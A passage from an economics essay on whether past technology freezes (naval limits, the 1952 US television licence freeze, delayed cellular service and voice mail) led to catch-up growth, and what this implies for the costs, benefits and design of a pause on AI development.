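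Readers suggested cases that Heninger's study had missed, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships while aircraft went on improving. After the limits ended in 1936, the United States built warships, especially aircraft carriers, very quickly. Heninger found possible overhang in the American fleet and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. A naval history blogger then convinced him that the tonnage figures were unreliable, in places by a factor of about ten. The Second World War also explains the carrier construction without any overhang.

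Another reader thought nuclear power has an overhang now, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. This reader expected some catch-up if the rules were relaxed, but only after the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories. Heninger had argued in the study that even advocates of nuclear power hope only to return to the costs of the 1960s, not to reach the lower costs that the old trend would imply by now. That trend rests on only four years of data, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened.

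A third objection was that, in the history of AI, researchers who got better hardware often beat the previous best results quickly by trying methods that the old hardware couldn't run.

#### Why catch-up might be rare

Heninger suggests several reasons why a temporary ban might not lead to faster progress afterwards. The political coalition that won the ban usually still exists when it is due to expire, so the ban is often extended. Investors and researchers leave a banned field, and researchers are slower to return. A ban can also slow progress in the field's inputs by taking away their customers. Racing drivers bought almost no jet engines, whereas AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for some specialised designs. He concludes that AI progress would more probably resume at its old speed or a slower one than at a faster one.

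These reasons apply more to a long ban than to a short one. Few engineers would change careers because of a six-month pause, and chipmakers place their orders well in advance. Catch-up is therefore most likely after the short pauses that companies are most likely to accept.

### Television after 1952

The Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets* makes it possible to follow American television through the end of the licence freeze in April 1952. The figures are for the end of June each year:

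| Year | Commercial stations | Households with a set (millions) | Increase over the previous year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 104 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 1951 | 107 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| 1952 | 108 | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| 1953 | 198 | 20.4 | 5.1 |
| 1954 | 402 | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| 1955 | 458 | 30.7 | 4.7 |
| 1956 | 496 | 34.9 | 4.2 |

The number of television stations more than quadrupled in three years, as companies that had been waiting for licences built at once. The number of households with a set grew by about five million a year both before and after the freeze ended. According to NBC's *N.B.C trade releases* (1954), Americans installed 5.4 million sets in 1953, fewer than in 1950, and nearly half of them were in places that got television only after the freeze. Sales in the older markets were slowing because many households there already had sets, and sales in the new markets made up the difference,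 which helps explain the steady growth.

The places that had waited for television caught up. Gentzkow (2006) reports in *Television and Voter Turnout* that in many markets the share of households with a set rose from zero to 70% in roughly five years. Television signals reached half the population by 1950, and 87% of households had a set by 1960. Even if every household without a set was in the half of the country that had waited, 74% of households there would have had one.

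During the freeze on new stations, manufacturers kept making five to seven million television sets a year and the networks kept producing programmes, so a city whose first station opened in 1953 could use both immediately. Growth there started late but was fast, though it did not make up for the years residents had gone without a local station.

Those years had some economic value. Marginal Revolution's *Television gets you to spend money* (2022) quotes the economist Woojin Kim's finding that retail sales during the freeze grew 3–4% more in counties with television than in those without. Cars accounted for a third of the difference. Higher sales don't necessarily mean families were better off, though, because they may have saved less or borrowed more.

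The delay also postponed television's harm to voter turnout. Gentzkow used the uneven arrival of television to estimate that it caused between a quarter and a half of the fall in American turnout since the 1950s. Viewers switched from newspapers and radio, which carried more political news, and in 1952 people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates for Congress. Counting only what viewers lost by waiting would leave out this harm.

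### Mobile telephones after 1983

The United States had about 92,000 cellular subscribers in 1984 and 7.6 million in 1991, according to *Telecommunications* (1992) from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. GAO's later testimony, *Telecommunications* (1995), counted more than 25 million by February 1995. The FCC's *Second Annual Report and Analysis of Competitive Market Conditions* (1997) reported about 44 million after 30% growth in 1996.

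This was fast growth, but there is no earlier American trend to compare it with, because the country had never had a cellular service. The yearly growth rate fell from 40–50% in the early 1990s to 30% in 1996, as usually happens when a product spreads. Nothing in the figures looks like a burst of catch-up growth, but they don't rule out a less obvious catch-up.

The price of a handset fell from $2,600 in 1983 to $250 in 1991, largely because chips became cheaper. If price was the main obstacle, an earlier start might have left the number of subscribers in 1996 much the same, and the delay would have hurt only the few who could afford a phone in the 1970s. If people mainly needed time to get used to the idea and companies needed time to build networks, the delay pushed back every stage of adoption. Estimates of the delay's cost depend heavily on which explanation is true.

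### What the delays cost

*Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) treats a missing product as one priced so high that nobody buys it. When the product goes on sale, each buyer gains the difference between the most they would have paid and the price. Consumer surplus is the total of these gains.

To estimate it, Hausman compared prices and subscriber numbers in the 30 largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993. He found a price elasticity of about 0.51, which means that a 10% rise in price cut the number of subscribers by about 5%. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the last buyer gives up when the price has risen by a further 1 ÷ 0.51 of its current level, and the average buyer gains half of that. So:

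consumer surplus = yearly spending ÷ (2 × elasticity)

Americans were spending about $24 billion a year on cellular service, which implies that it was worth about $24 billion a year more to them than they paid. Hausman considered this a low estimate. The estimate rose to about $50 billion with a curved demand line, which allows for some buyers valuing the service far more than others.

He then estimated what customers would have gained in 1983 if the service had begun ten years earlier. Assuming the same demand as in 1994 but prices 50% higher, he got $33.5 billion in 1994 dollars. If demand was also only half as great, the gain was $16.7 billion. He put the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion. A 1991 study by Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley, which also assumed a ten-year delay, had estimated the cost at about $85 billion.

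Ariel Pakes, one of two economists who published comments with the paper, objected that the calculation requires estimating demand at prices nobody had ever charged, so the result depends heavily on assumptions. With an elasticity below 1, the curved demand line implies an infinite gain, so Hausman had to measure from 1985 prices instead. Pakes still found the lower estimate believable, since some businesspeople surely valued a mobile phone at more than $100 a month.

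Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, argued that a 50% higher price was far too low for 1983, when handsets cost about ten times as much as in 1991. He also pointed out that an earlier service might have been a monopoly.

The handset price is the most serious problem with Hausman's estimate. His loss is about $76 a month for each subscriber. At that rate, if only one million people had subscribed in 1983, instead of a number close to that of 1994, the loss that year would have been about $0.9 billion. The keenest customers would have valued the service more than that, but the total would still be far below $33.5 billion. Hausman also assumed a longer delay than the evidence firmly supports, since regulation may have caused as little as four years of it. But he left out the companies' lost profits and the inventions that other firms never attempted because they expected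 similar delays, which would make the loss larger. The true cost could be anywhere from a few billion dollars to around his $100 billion.

Hausman's estimate for voice mail is firmer. In 1981 the FCC refused to let AT&T build it into the telephone network, fearing that the company would subsidise it from ordinary phone bills, and a court order then kept the local Bell companies out until 1988. They launched it in 1990, five to seven years late. He estimated that customers gained about $1.3 billion a year from it, with a likely range of $0.5 billion to $2.1 billion. Fewer people wanted voice mail than a mobile phone, and those who did could buy an answering machine instead. He complains that regulators never compared this loss with the harm they were trying to prevent.

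AT&T itself had once predicted about one million cellular subscribers by 1999, which was too low by a factor of more than 40. Anyone who had used that forecast to calculate the cost of waiting would have found it small. People who decide on a delay usually have to guess at benefits nobody has seen yet.

### Which inputs would grow during an AI pause

An AI pause could leave more or less room for catch-up, depending on what it stopped:

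| What stops | Chips | Methods | Data | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Keep growing | Keep improving | Keeps growing, without feedback from users of the new model | Keep improving |
| Larger training runs | Keep growing | Keep improving, perhaps more slowly | Keeps growing | Stay in use, but nobody trains a larger one |
| Use of new models in AI research | Keep growing | Improve at the pace older models allow | Keeps growing | Developers finish them but can't yet use them for research |
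| Training and research, under a treaty | Inspectors track new ones | Mostly stop | Grows as people use existing models | None beyond those already trained |

At the growth rates used earlier to estimate China's lag, chips multiply effective compute by 2.5 a year and better methods multiply it by 3, for a combined 7.5. If governments banned only larger training runs for two years, developers would end the ban with 6.25 times the compute and methods 9 times as efficient. The first new run could then use 56 times the effective compute of the last run before the ban, the same as if there had been no ban. A model due in the first month of the ban would come almost two years late, while one due just after it ended would be late only by the months needed to train it.

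A pause that also stopped other growth would have a lasting effect:

lasting delay in years = ln(growth missed) ÷ ln(7.5)

If research on methods stopped too, developers would miss a ninefold gain and stay about 1.1 years behind the old trend. If research continued but the supply of chips stopped growing, they would miss a 6.25-fold gain and stay about 0.9 years behind. Stopping both would keep them the full two years behind. Some researchers estimate that methods improve sixfold a year. At that rate, stopping only research would keep developers about 1.3 years behind, and stopping only the growth in chips about 0.7 years.

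The real catch-up could be smaller, because researchers would have no large runs on which to test methods that work only at scale, and companies might order fewer chips if they could not train on them. It could also be larger, because developers could use the chips they had reserved for pretraining to run more copies of existing models to do AI research. Customers' conversations and code would keep adding to the training data unless a rule forbade developers to train on them, and existing models could generate more data.

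A ban on releases alone would allow the most catch-up, because developers would keep training and, when the ban ended, release stronger models than the ones they had withheld.

### What a pause would have to achieve

People would lose less from a short AI pause than they did from the delay in cellular service, because they could keep using existing models, just as people without voice mail could use answering machines. Suppose a customer gains $100 a year from current models beyond what they pay, and would gain $130 from the next generation. They would lose $30 from a one-year pause. The loss would be much greater if the next models could discover medicines that current ones can't, because catching up later would not help patients who died during the pause.

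The dispute over a very long halt is about whether the world can prosper without advanced AI. Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thought that without it, catastrophe or steep decline within a century was more likely than not. He still favoured short, carefully designed pauses. Heninger finds the fear of a future without advanced AI exaggerated. American regulation made new nuclear plants too expensive to build for decades, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

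A short pause can be worthwhile even if it reduces the chance of a disaster only slightly. If the year's delay does 30 units of harm and a disaster would do 10,000, the pause is worth having if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. But a pause would not reduce that chance if nobody did useful safety work during it, and fast growth afterwards could increase it by leaving researchers less time to study each new model.

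The most useful work during a pause would still apply after the jump in compute. A detailed study of today's models might be of little help in understanding one trained with 56 times the effective compute. Better protection against theft, inspectors who can check what data centres are doing, and tests that work on stronger models would all still matter. Biologists used their halt and the months after it to develop safer bacteria, which was work of this kind, while the FCC spent much of the television freeze on colour.

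Regulators could also use the kind of cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo favour to spread out the catch-up. If the cap let effective compute grow only 7.5-fold a year after a two-year pause, developers would stay two years behind the old trend for as long as the cap lasted. Regulators would need the same inspectors as during the pause, and companies with idle chips would have a strong reason to lobby for a higher cap.
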